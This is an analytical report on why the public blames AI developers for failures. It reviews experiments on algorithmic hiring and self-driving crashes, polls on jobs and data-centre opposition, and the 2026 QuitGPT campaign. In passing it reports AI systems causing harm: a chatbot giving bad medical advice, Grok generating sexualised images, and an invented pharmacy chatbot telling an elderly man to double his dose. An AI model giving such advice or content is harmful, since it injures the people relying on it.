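The university lost more goodwill by letting an algorithm misjudge people's personalities than by letting employees do so. A further study found a similar reversal when Fiat Chrysler promised more human supervision after the recall. The company scored 4.13 when an algorithm had made the error and 4.63 when a person had, with higher scores meaning a better opinion of the organisation, though the difference was only just significant.

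Srinivasan and Abi argue that people hold an algorithm more responsible when it seems more human, which happens when it has a name, can learn, holds a conversation or does a task that needs judgement. The hiring studies fit this explanation poorly. Participants judged the algorithm in those studies leniently even though it could learn. When Bigman and colleagues described an algorithm as "just like a human", people thought it was more prejudiced but were no more outraged.

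If the brand results carry over to chatbots, developers can expect little leniency. Anthropic's Claude has a human name, learned from data, converses with its users and advises them on matters of judgement, so it has all four features that removed the advantage. The recent chatbot research is compatible with this, since participants in both Petersen and Almor's "Dr. A.I." experiment and the 2026 study of misuse and misalignment blamed the developer most. But Petersen and Almor did not include a human doctor who gave the same bad advice, so their study can't show whether the leniency has gone.

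### Drivers, cars and manufacturers

In many incidents, a person and a machine both make mistakes. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied such cases in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In their stories, a car with a human driver and a machine driver killed a pedestrian. One drove and the other was supposed to step in if needed, with the roles reversed in some versions. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

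When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, and it hardly mattered whether the driver was a human or a machine. When both failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants in the first two studies blamed the human more, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale. Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was present. In the second study, they gave a fully automated car a blame rating of 76, compared with 60 for a machine that made the same mistake with a human supervisor.

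As in the hiring studies, the effect was smaller in a more representative sample. With stories that looked like newspaper articles, the gap was 11 points among online volunteers and 2.6 points in a national sample of 2,000 Americans. The machine's average rating in the national sample was about 66, so people still blamed it heavily. The "machine" in these stories was sometimes the car and sometimes the company that designed it, and participants judged the two similarly.

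Other researchers have found more blame for the machine.

- Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, ran an experiment with 2,647 people, who blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers when the story left out the details of the accident.
- The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study of partly automated cars in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver.
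- In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people divided blame among five parties. When the car was fully autonomous, they blamed its user little and the manufacturer and the government a great deal.

Yet *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises a study that supports Awad and colleagues. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid.

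Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the stories specify. Awad and colleagues told readers exactly what each driver had done wrong. A reader who knows only that a self-driving car hit someone has to guess, and may well assume that the technology failed. This is bad for developers because first reports of an accident usually lack details. When nobody is at the wheel, there are also fewer people to share the blame.

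People may blame a self-driving car's manufacturer even when another driver caused the accident. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 5,284 participants in which the self-driving car was not at fault. Participants judged its maker more liable for the damage than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. The self-driving car caught their attention, so they thought more about what it could have done differently. For example, someone who reads that a human driver ran a red light and hit a driverless taxi may wonder why the taxi didn't brake sooner, but not wonder this about an ordinary taxi.

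Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient toward manufacturers when the driver had also made a mistake. But Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, concluded that manufacturers were right to worry about lawsuits, and *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports that judges are biased against self-driving cars. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot killed a woman after reaching for a dropped phone. The jury found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

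In that verdict, jurors blamed the human more than the company, much as Awad and colleagues would have predicted, but were still angry enough with the company to punish it. The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla oversold Autopilot and withheld data about the crash. Those accusations concern what people at Tesla did, so even jurors who were lenient toward the software could still blame the company.

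### What a short story leaves out

Most participants in these experiments were Americans who read a few paragraphs online for a small payment, sometimes as little as 30 cents. Many of the companies were fictional, such as AeonTech, so participants had never used their products, had no existing resentment of their founders, and were not affected by their failures.

Invented companies are useful because readers' existing opinions can't distort the comparison. But those opinions also affect how people respond to a real incident. A reader who already distrusts Meta needs less evidence to conclude that it acted badly. The studies that named Twitter and Fiat Chrysler are more realistic in this respect, though the researchers made up who or what had caused the errors.

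The timing is also artificial, because participants gave their ratings straight after reading, before they could forget the story, talk it over or learn that the company had lied. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that real accidents come with more emotional details, opinion articles and the views of community leaders. They also point out that answers about imaginary situations are least reliable when people predict their own behaviour, and may be more realistic when people judge others. This gives some reason to trust the ratings of blame, but an outrage rating of 65 out of 100 is a poor basis for predicting that someone will cancel a subscription.

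In experiments on blame, researchers ask every participant to judge the company. Outside an experiment, many people would read about a biased hiring tool, feel briefly annoyed and never think about who made it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which details increase blame than of how many people would blame a company without being asked.

### Whether one failure hurts other companies

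Spillover occurs when the failure of one system or company reduces trust in others. A competitor's chatbot failure could damage the reputation of even a developer with a good safety record.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on AI that governments use, for example to allocate benefits. People who learned that one algorithm had failed were more likely to expect another to fail. This effect was weaker for human officials. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that algorithms are much more alike than people are. A claimant who hears that one agency's software wrongly cut someone's payments may therefore expect the same from another agency's software, but would be less likely to expect one clerk to repeat another's mistake.

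*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested how one chatbot's immoral behaviour affects opinions of AIs in general. In the first experiment, 720 people read about either a chatbot or a human assistant. Immoral behaviour lowered opinions of the assistant and of its whole group, about equally for chatbots and humans. In the second, 684 people read about a named individual described simply as an AI or a human. Immoral behaviour still lowered opinions of AIs in general, but no longer of humans in general. Only the second experiment therefore supports the double standard in the title. If that result holds up, giving a chatbot a distinctive name will not stop its bad behaviour from damaging opinions of other chatbots.

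Based on the two papers and the rise in fear of all self-driving cars after the Tempe crash, an incident probably harms trust in AI beyond the system involved. Neither paper tested competing developers, so they do not show that a failure by OpenAI would drive customers away from Anthropic. A failure could even help a competitor if people want to keep using AI and look for a safer supplier. People could also trust every chatbot less and still switch from the one that failed to a rival.

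When one AI system fails, it is sometimes reasonable to suspect others. Many products from different companies run on the same few models, so a fault in one product may well exist in others. Customers usually can't tell which products share a model, so suspecting all of them is fairly sensible.

### What turns an error into a grievance

Five accusations come up repeatedly when an error makes people angry at a company: that it knew about the danger, profited from it, hid the facts, harmed someone vulnerable or had promised something different. The experimental evidence that these contribute to anger is stronger for some than for others, and much of it is indirect.

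People blame a developer that knew about a fault and left it alone. Stojilović and colleagues found that blame depended heavily on "prevention effort" as well as intention, and such a developer has made no effort at prevention. Zhai, in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people in China and South Korea held the users of driverless cars responsible for accidents because they expected users to foresee the consequences. They would presumably expect more of the manufacturer, though Zhai's finding is about users. The Meta case is more direct evidence, because staff had approved the offending rules in writing and nobody could call them a software error.

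**The developer profited.** People are suspicious of profit even before anything goes wrong. *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) found that participants thought a hypothetical organisation did more harm when it was labelled "for-profit" instead of "non-profit", though the study was not about AI incidents. Nearly every large developer makes money or hopes to, so profit alone can't explain why some incidents cause far more anger than others. Profit probably matters most when it explains why a company ignored a warning.

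**The developer hid the facts.** The evidence for this comes mainly from case histories. After the Cruise accident in San Francisco, California's regulators accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report to federal investigators. A human driver had hit the pedestrian first, so Cruise could have presented itself as partly a victim of bad luck, but concealment made that much harder. Concealment also suggests that a company knew it had done something wrong, so this accusation is hard to separate from the first.

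**The victim was vulnerable.** The evidence for this also comes from cases, such as Meta's, which involved children and a cognitively impaired man. The hiring experiments varied whether victims suffered because of sex, race or age, but not how well they could protect themselves. The severity of the harm had less effect than one might expect. In the study with five parties, a more serious crash increased the blame on the government but did not change how blame differed between types of vehicle.

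**The developer had promised otherwise.** *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2024) links blame to what people believe a car can do, and advertising influences those beliefs. The evidence on whether hypocrisy makes people angrier is mixed. Bigman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were angrier at socially responsible companies that behaved badly, yet their own participants were least outraged when the algorithm came from an egalitarian developer. People may assume that a company with a reputation for decency made an honest mistake, but hold a specific promise about the product against it. No experiment covered here compares the two effects. The answer would matter to Anthropic, which advertises its concern for safety.

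Knowledge, profit and concealment all direct attention to people who made a choice and who can have the motives that an algorithm seems to lack. In the hiring study, the character of Beyond Computers' programmers had much the same effect. Vulnerability and broken promises affect blame less directly, by raising the standard of care that people expect.

### One incident in two versions

An invented example shows how these accusations combine. A 71-year-old man misses a blood pressure tablet and asks a pharmacy chatbot called Juniper what to do. Juniper tells him to take two. He faints, falls and spends two nights in hospital.

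In the first version, the developer has tested thousands of questions about missed doses without finding this error. It supplies Juniper at cost to a public health service, and the app tells users to check dosage advice with a pharmacist. When the developer hears about the fall, it switches off dosage advice and gives the family a copy of the conversation.

In the second version, an employee had reported the same error four months earlier, but managers kept the feature because it helped sell premium subscriptions. Advertisements promised that Juniper was "as careful as your pharmacist", and the company marketed it to people who, like the man, had memory problems. When his daughter asked for the conversation, the company falsely told her it had kept no record.

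In both versions, the software makes the same mistake and the man suffers the same injury. Readers of the first version would probably still hold the developer somewhat responsible, as the students did with Dr. A.I., but they could also see the mistake as an honest failure. Readers of the second version can be angry at the managers.

The accusation that the company knew about the error seems more serious than the accusation that it profited from Juniper, and that knowledge makes several of the other details look worse. If the employee had never reported the error, the managers would have sold a popular feature that they believed was safe, and the advertisement would look overconfident instead of dishonest. The false answer to the daughter would still be indefensible. If the company had known about the error but made no money from Juniper, most of the grievance would remain.

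That is only an intuition about a made-up case, but researchers could test it. With five details that are each either present or absent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32, versions of the story. If 50 people read each version, the experiment needs 1,600 participants, and the effect of each detail comes from comparing 800 people who saw it with 800 who did not. By the usual standard of an 80% chance of detection, the smallest effect such a comparison could reliably find is:

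2.8 × √(2 ÷ 800) = 0.14 standard deviations

That is a third of the gap in outrage in the main hiring study. Testing whether profit matters more when the company knew about the danger would be harder, because it means comparing four groups of 400. The smallest detectable difference would double to 0.28 standard deviations.

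## Jobs, electricity and distrust: the grievances an incident adds to

Unlike the invented companies in the blame experiments, real developers face people who may already blame AI for a lost job or a higher electricity bill. Some commentators think these older complaints explain the backlash better than any incident does. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (spring 2026) attributed public anger to a shaky job market, rising prices, the concentration of wealth and the way AI executives talk about the future. If that is right, an incident mostly gives people an occasion to express existing resentment, and they would dislike even a developer that prevented every accident.

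### Fear for jobs

Most Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs, and they did well before 2026. In the yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The figure had been 75% before that, so part of the increase reversed a small dip. This fear can help explain why many people dislike AI, but because it was already common, it is less useful for explaining why the dislike grew.

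Young adults changed their minds much more.

| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to reduce jobs | 62% | 75% |
| Expect AI to increase jobs | 14% | 5% |
| Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 30% | 20% |
| Do not trust businesses at all on this | 29% | 41% |
| Think AI does more harm than good | 36% | 47% |

In 2025, people under 30 were less worried about jobs than the rest of the country, but a year later they were nearly as worried. Their trust in business fell over the same period, which would fit with worry about finding work turning them against AI in general. But the influence could also run the other way, because someone who dislikes AI for other reasons may expect it to have bad effects on everything, including jobs.

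People worry less about their own households than about the country. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 American adults, in which 53% feared that AI could put them or someone they lived with out of work and 37% did not. The software company Intuit had announced the month before that it would cut 17% of its staff, but the economy as a whole was adding jobs at a healthy rate, so most of the 53% were probably reacting to news and predictions rather than to a layoff at home. The poll also found that 73% were worried about the increased use of AI in general, up from 68% in 2023. That rise is too gradual to trace to any one event.

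The largest survey on the subject was paid for by an AI developer, Anthropic (2026). In November and December 2025, YouGov showed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over a list of 20 possible harms. Job loss was the most common worry, both overall (64%) and in every state. The threshold was low, since people counted as worried if they chose anything above the lowest of five levels. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. Anthropic suggests that experience may build useful skills or reveal what AI can't do. But people whose jobs AI threatens may also prefer to avoid it, in which case persuading them to use it would not reduce their worry.

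The two surveys disagree about education. Anthropic found that worry about job loss was nearly ten points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with no more than a high school education, whereas Reuters found that fear for one's household was fairly even across education levels. The difference matters for predicting backlash, because well-educated professionals are among the people best placed to organise it.

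### How opinion turned against data centres

Data centres are large buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. According to Lichtenberg, public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. At the start of February, Bordelon and Miller (2026) still wrote in *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* that national opinion could go either way.

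Two sets of polls can be used to check that date. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) gives three readings of whether registered voters would accept data centres in their local area. Heatmap, a climate and energy publication, has asked four times about building one near the respondent's home, and NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports the results. Heatmap's pollster, Embold Research, is an arm of Change Research, so the two sets probably use similar methods, though their questions are not identical.

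| Date | Poll | Opposed to a local data centre |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Change Research | 26% |
| August 2025 | Heatmap | 42% |
| December 2025 | Change Research | 52% |
| February 2026 | Heatmap | 51% |
| April 2026 | Change Research | 65% |
| May 2026 | Heatmap | 70% |
| August 2026 | Heatmap | 75% |

Together, the polls suggest that opposition doubled during 2025, stopped rising over the winter and then rose by about 14 points between February and early April. Lichtenberg's date therefore fits the second rise, but half of the total increase had already happened by then. Early in 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data centres in their area, so many were forming a first opinion.

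Other pollsters found less opposition, but it was also rising. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and a quarter did. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that opposition to a data centre within three miles rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

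No AI incident stands out as the cause of the jump. Sharma's letter appeared in February and governments were pursuing xAI over Grok's sexualised images early in the year, but neither had anything to do with data centres. Local campaigning is a more likely cause. According to Data Center Watch (2026), which tracks disputes over data centres, the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026. The polls don't show whether those groups persuaded their neighbours or formed because the neighbours were already angry.

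### What residents object to

The reasons people give depend heavily on how pollsters ask. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centres consume; 18% mentioned water and 18% electricity. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned economic harm, including higher bills. Yet in a survey of 6,872 voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, 67% pointed to rising energy bills and 59% complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations, according to Fortune (2026). Many people probably think of water or noise first, but agree that bills are a problem once a pollster mentions them.

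Some of Gallup's other results suggest that the environment matters more than money. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 78% of people who worry about environmental quality opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of people who don't. The gap was only eight points between people who worry about the cost and supply of energy and those who don't. Overall, 71% opposed a local data centre in March 2026, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

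Higher energy bills can turn potential supporters against a local data centre. E&E News reports that in a Politico poll from early 2026, 48% of people who had said they could support one would oppose it if it added $25 to their monthly energy bill, and almost 60% would at $50.

The complaint about bills has some basis in fact. NationofChange describes an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, of 130 transmission projects that regulators approved across seven states in 2024. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and their only purpose was to connect private data centres to the grid. Utilities recovered more than 95% of that cost from all their retail customers instead of charging the companies that wanted the connections.

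It is much harder to tell how much a data centre has raised any one household's bill. A resident of Oneonta, New York, told a public meeting in August that their household's electricity bill had risen from $250 in October 2025 to $529 in July 2026. October is mild and July is hot, so air conditioning may account for some of the difference. Still, people can be angry without knowing the exact effect on their bills, and more than half of respondents to a Heatmap poll held data centres largely responsible for rising electricity prices.

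Americans' opinions of several other effects of data centres also worsened during 2026. The share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% in January to 49% in the summer, according to *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026). The share who thought they were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and for home energy costs from 38% to 50%. Opinions of their effects on local jobs and tax revenue, the usual arguments in favour, also worsened, though no more than about a quarter of people called data centres mostly bad for either.

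It is unclear whether people oppose data centres themselves or the AI they run. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) used the Milltown survey to argue that data centres have become a stand-in for anger about AI, because only a small fraction of opponents live near one. (Milltown advises leading AI developers, which might prefer either answer.) But Change Research tested this more directly in April by telling some voters that data centres power technologies "such as artificial intelligence" and others only that they store and process information. Nationally, 55% of the first group and 51% of the second opposed building them, a difference at the edge of sampling error, and the wording hardly affected opposition to local construction. However, many voters may have thought of AI by then without being reminded.

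### Blocked projects and new laws

Local opposition has stopped or delayed a good deal of data center construction. Cancellations rose from two in 2023 to six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to a Heatmap count cited in Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Data Center Watch uses a wider measure that also counts delays.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value |
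|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), which adds that the affected projects were more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. The fall from the first quarter could mean that opponents were becoming less effective, or that companies had stopped proposing projects where they expected opposition. The totals overstate the computing capacity the industry has lost, because a company can finish a delayed project later or build it in another county. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents voted against it, according to Fortune (2026).

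Local governments acted before most states did. By August, more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centres, some with no project pending. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month moratorium after companies approached neighbouring towns, and Independence County, Arkansas, which imposed one until 2031 because of its limited water supply.

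State legislators used to compete for data centers. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) compared 308 earlier bills, mostly from the states, with 473 from the 2026 sessions and found that the share offering new or larger incentives fell from 32% to 11%. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, but others can check the count easily enough. Fourteen state legislatures considered restrictions on new construction, and Maine's approved a moratorium, which the governor vetoed.

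On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity. The halt lasts for up to a year while officials study the centres' effects on the grid, water and air (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). The legislature had passed its own bill in June. In early December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that a measure with stringent rules was still on its way to the governor's desk. In Texas, Republican Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause in new grid connections and an audit of projects.

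This is backlash in the strict sense, since companies lose money and time to it. Cloud and property companies build many of these centres, so the firm that loses a planning vote may not develop any chatbot. But AI developers need the computing power, and Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) quotes analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley who called public pushback "a binding constraint" on the industry.

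### Distrust of leaders, and the parties' different views

In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%. Quinnipiac also found that most people have little trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Anthropic asked what would best make AI serve humanity, the most popular answer was to hold AI companies legally liable for harm, which 47% put among their top three.

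The New Republic argues that executives have brought much of this on themselves. For years they alternately warned that AI might exterminate humanity and predicted that it would take people's jobs, while asking for hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. As a result, the magazine says, quoting the journalist Jasmine Sun, people see AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". In the magazine's view, company promises have not helped much because the companies' political activity contradicts them. OpenAI published proposals for sharing the wealth from AI, while its president, Greg Brockman, put millions into a group that opposes state regulation. This is a left-leaning magazine's argument, not a measurement, but many voters seem to share the complaint about who will gain, judging by Milltown's 59%.

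Democrats and Republicans increasingly disagree about particular companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's 100 most visible brands, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By 2026 the gap was 12 points (Axios, 2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. The most obvious explanation is that President Trump returned to office during this period and embraced the industry. The wider gap doesn't show whether Democrats soured on OpenAI, Republicans warmed to it, or both.

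Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of only one point. It ranked 15th overall, compared with 68th for OpenAI. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute may have won over some Democrats who distrust the rest of the industry. If so, a single public event affected one developer's reputation, though the event was a policy dispute in which nobody was harmed.

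Republicans have a better opinion of most AI companies, but they tend not to want a data centre nearby. In an October CNBC poll, nearly 55% of people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports that 29% of them would support a data centre within ten miles of home and 40% would oppose it. Among Democrats, 80% were opposed. Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI also fell more than other groups' during the past year, from 41% to 35% in Gallup's survey, though they remained the most trusting.

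### Why few voters put AI first

Despite these grievances, only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues, while 27% expected it to cause human extinction. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical as long as people don't see its effects in their own lives. One result from the same poll supports this. For most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation, but they did not oppose one in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI is already most common.

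In the Politico poll that asked about electricity bills, 50% of adults chose cost of living, making it the leading concern. Someone angry that a data centre has raised electricity prices will probably name prices as the issue, not AI. The 6% is a fair measure of how many people rank AI itself highly, but it leaves out a good deal of discontent that AI has helped to cause.

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, feared that only a crisis would raise AI's salience. Jain drew a comparison with abortion. Polls had long shown that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but they did not show how much overturning it would hurt Republicans until the court did so in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because the court's decision changed the law for millions of people at once, and few AI incidents have affected so many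 people so directly.

### Incidents or complaints?

If incidents drive public opinion, it should change abruptly after prominent ones and stay fairly flat in between. It should change most among people who heard about the incident and on questions about the type of harm involved. If complaints drive opinion, it should keep changing between incidents, and most among people with something at stake, such as young jobseekers or households whose bills have risen.

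By this test, the complaints have shifted opinion more than incidents have so far. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm rose before the alarming news of 2026, not after it. In Heatmap's polls, opposition to data centres rose by 33 points in a year without any disaster at a data centre, whereas fear of self-driving cars rose by ten points after the death in Tempe. Opinion on data centres also changed too quickly for that complaint to be called "slow-building".

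But these complaints do not seem to add up to a general hostility to AI. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country showed no real change, going from 42% to 39%. If anger about electricity were turning people against AI as a whole, that share should have risen too. Frequent users of AI were also much less likely to expect a negative effect than people who never used it (29% against 54%), yet the two groups opposed data centres almost equally. The conflict over data centres may be more like an ordinary planning dispute, on an enormous scale, than the stand-in Axios describes.

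A smooth trend is also weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that incidents change attitudes. Each layoff announcement, rate increase or angry council meeting is a distinct event for the people involved, but hundreds of them, spread across the country and over a year, would look like gradual change in a national poll that comes out every few months. The same could be true of minor chatbot failures that only local newspapers covered. The trend does count against the idea that a few famous incidents caused most of the change.

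The two explanations can both be right if a complaint makes people react more strongly to an incident. In that case, polls taken just before and after a serious incident would show hostility to AI companies rising more in states where electricity bills have jumped than in similar states where they have been stable.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable bills | 40% | 43% | 3 points |
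| Sharply higher bills | 50% | 57% | 7 points |

If the states are otherwise alike, higher bills account for the ten-point gap before the incident. The incident adds three points where bills were stable and seven where they had risen. The extra four points appear only where people had both a grievance and an incident to connect it with. If the change were three points in both groups of states, the effects of the bills and the incident would just add together. If it were zero in both, the incident would have made no difference.

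Detecting that extra four points would take a survey of about 9,600 people, before any allowance for weighting. The calculation combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error, so if all four groups are the same size, its margin of error is twice the margin for one group. A four-point margin therefore requires a two-point margin for each group, which takes about 2,400 people per group. Pew questioned 10,548 adults for its summer survey on data centres, so a study of this size is feasible if half of the interviews happen to come before the incident.

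## From disapproval to action: users, employees and voters

People can sometimes stop a data centre by objecting at a planning meeting. Those who object to a chatbot need another way to impose consequences on its developer, and most people who think badly of AI never try to find one.

### Using AI while distrusting it

Americans used AI more in the same year that their opinion of it got worse. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, the share who had used it to create images rose from 16% to 24%, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. In March 2026, only 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year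 earlier.

Some Americans use AI even though they expect it to do more harm than good, so these averages don't just combine enthusiasts who use it more with critics who avoid it. In March, 51% had used AI for research and 55% expected more harm than good, so at least 6% must be in both groups, and the true overlap is surely much larger. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report for the progressive polling group Navigator Research, described a similar combination in September, when opinion of AI had dropped sharply since December, yet a majority of Americans reported using it at least once a day.

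More people in Britain seem to be limiting their use of AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a June survey of 2,055 adults in which 42% deliberately limited how much AI they used. Judging by the reasons people gave, this does not appear to be the start of a boycott. The most common reason was concern about privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already did (22%). Some of those who limited their use were positive about AI. Generation Z was more likely than older groups both to use AI regularly and to limit its use.

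Quitting an AI product inconveniences the user and barely affects the company. A student who gives up ChatGPT loses help with tonight's essay, but is only one of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users and quite possibly never paid. Many people also have little choice. In the same British survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to, and an employee whose firm has added a chatbot to its email software can't cancel the contract. Some of the harshest critics can't quit because they were never customers.

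### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work at the Pentagon. Anthropic had just refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had decided to bar it from government work. Many users thought OpenAI had taken a contract that a competitor had turned down on principle. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions and delete the app.

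OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on the Saturday, argued that the deal had more guardrails than any previous classified deal, including Anthropic's. The models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would keep control of their safety systems, and its security-cleared engineers would be involved.

The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates how many people download, open and delete apps. The table uses the firm's US figures from Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026). Each percentage is the change from the previous day.

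| Date | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 27 February | Downloads up 14% | Downloads up 37% |
| Saturday, 28 February | Uninstalls up 295%, downloads down 13% | Downloads up 51%, first place in Apple's App Store |
| Sunday, 1 March | Downloads down 5% | Daily users up 8% |
| Monday, 2 March | More than 5,000 one-star reviews | More downloads than ChatGPT for the first time |
| Tuesday, 3 March | Uninstalls up 8% | Still in first place |

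An increase of 295% means nearly four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday. From Saturday to Tuesday, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of people behind these percentages, and few people delete a popular app on an ordinary day. If one American user in 1,000 normally deleted the app each day, tripling that rate for four days would add eight people in 1,000, or less than 1% of users.

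The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less than the number deleting it. Its daily American users fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but the number probably drops every weekend because many people use ChatGPT for work. Lee puts the number of users at only 2% below the week before. Downloads on Sunday were about 6% lower than on Thursday, before the deal.

Claude, which had ranked 124th in the App Store a month earlier, gained a lot relative to its size. Its American downloads doubled in two days, its daily users rose by 27% in three days, and its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 60% in two days. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. If the ratio was similar in the United States, and all of Claude's additional users had abandoned ChatGPT, they would have made up less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's audience.

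It is unclear how many of the people who deleted the app later reinstalled it, because Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, so uninstalls are a poor measure of lost revenue. The number of daily users was nearly normal, which suggests that the great majority never left.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI amended the contract on Monday, three days after agreeing to it. The original text allowed the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes". It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only in line with existing law. That left a gap, because American agencies can lawfully buy personal data, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers.

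The new text barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the models without a new agreement. Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", Axios reported. He also wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

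Critics doubted that the amendment closed the gap. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* asked what a ban on "intentional" surveillance means for Americans whose records sit in a large dataset. If an analyst uses the model to search millions of purchased phone locations for one foreign suspect, it will process the movements of many Americans whom nobody meant to track. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages that week had raised further questions about how willing the company was to do the government's bidding.

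The timing suggests that the criticism forced the change, but customers weren't the only critics. According to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and Altman's announcement was originally a message to staff. Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter, according to Townhall, a conservative news site. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered". Altman may have worried more about losing researchers than 1% of his users.

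Uninstalls rose again the day after the amendment, which suggests that users were still angry. One day's figure is weak evidence, but people who had already moved to Claude had little reason to read the new clauses.

### Why a substitute matters

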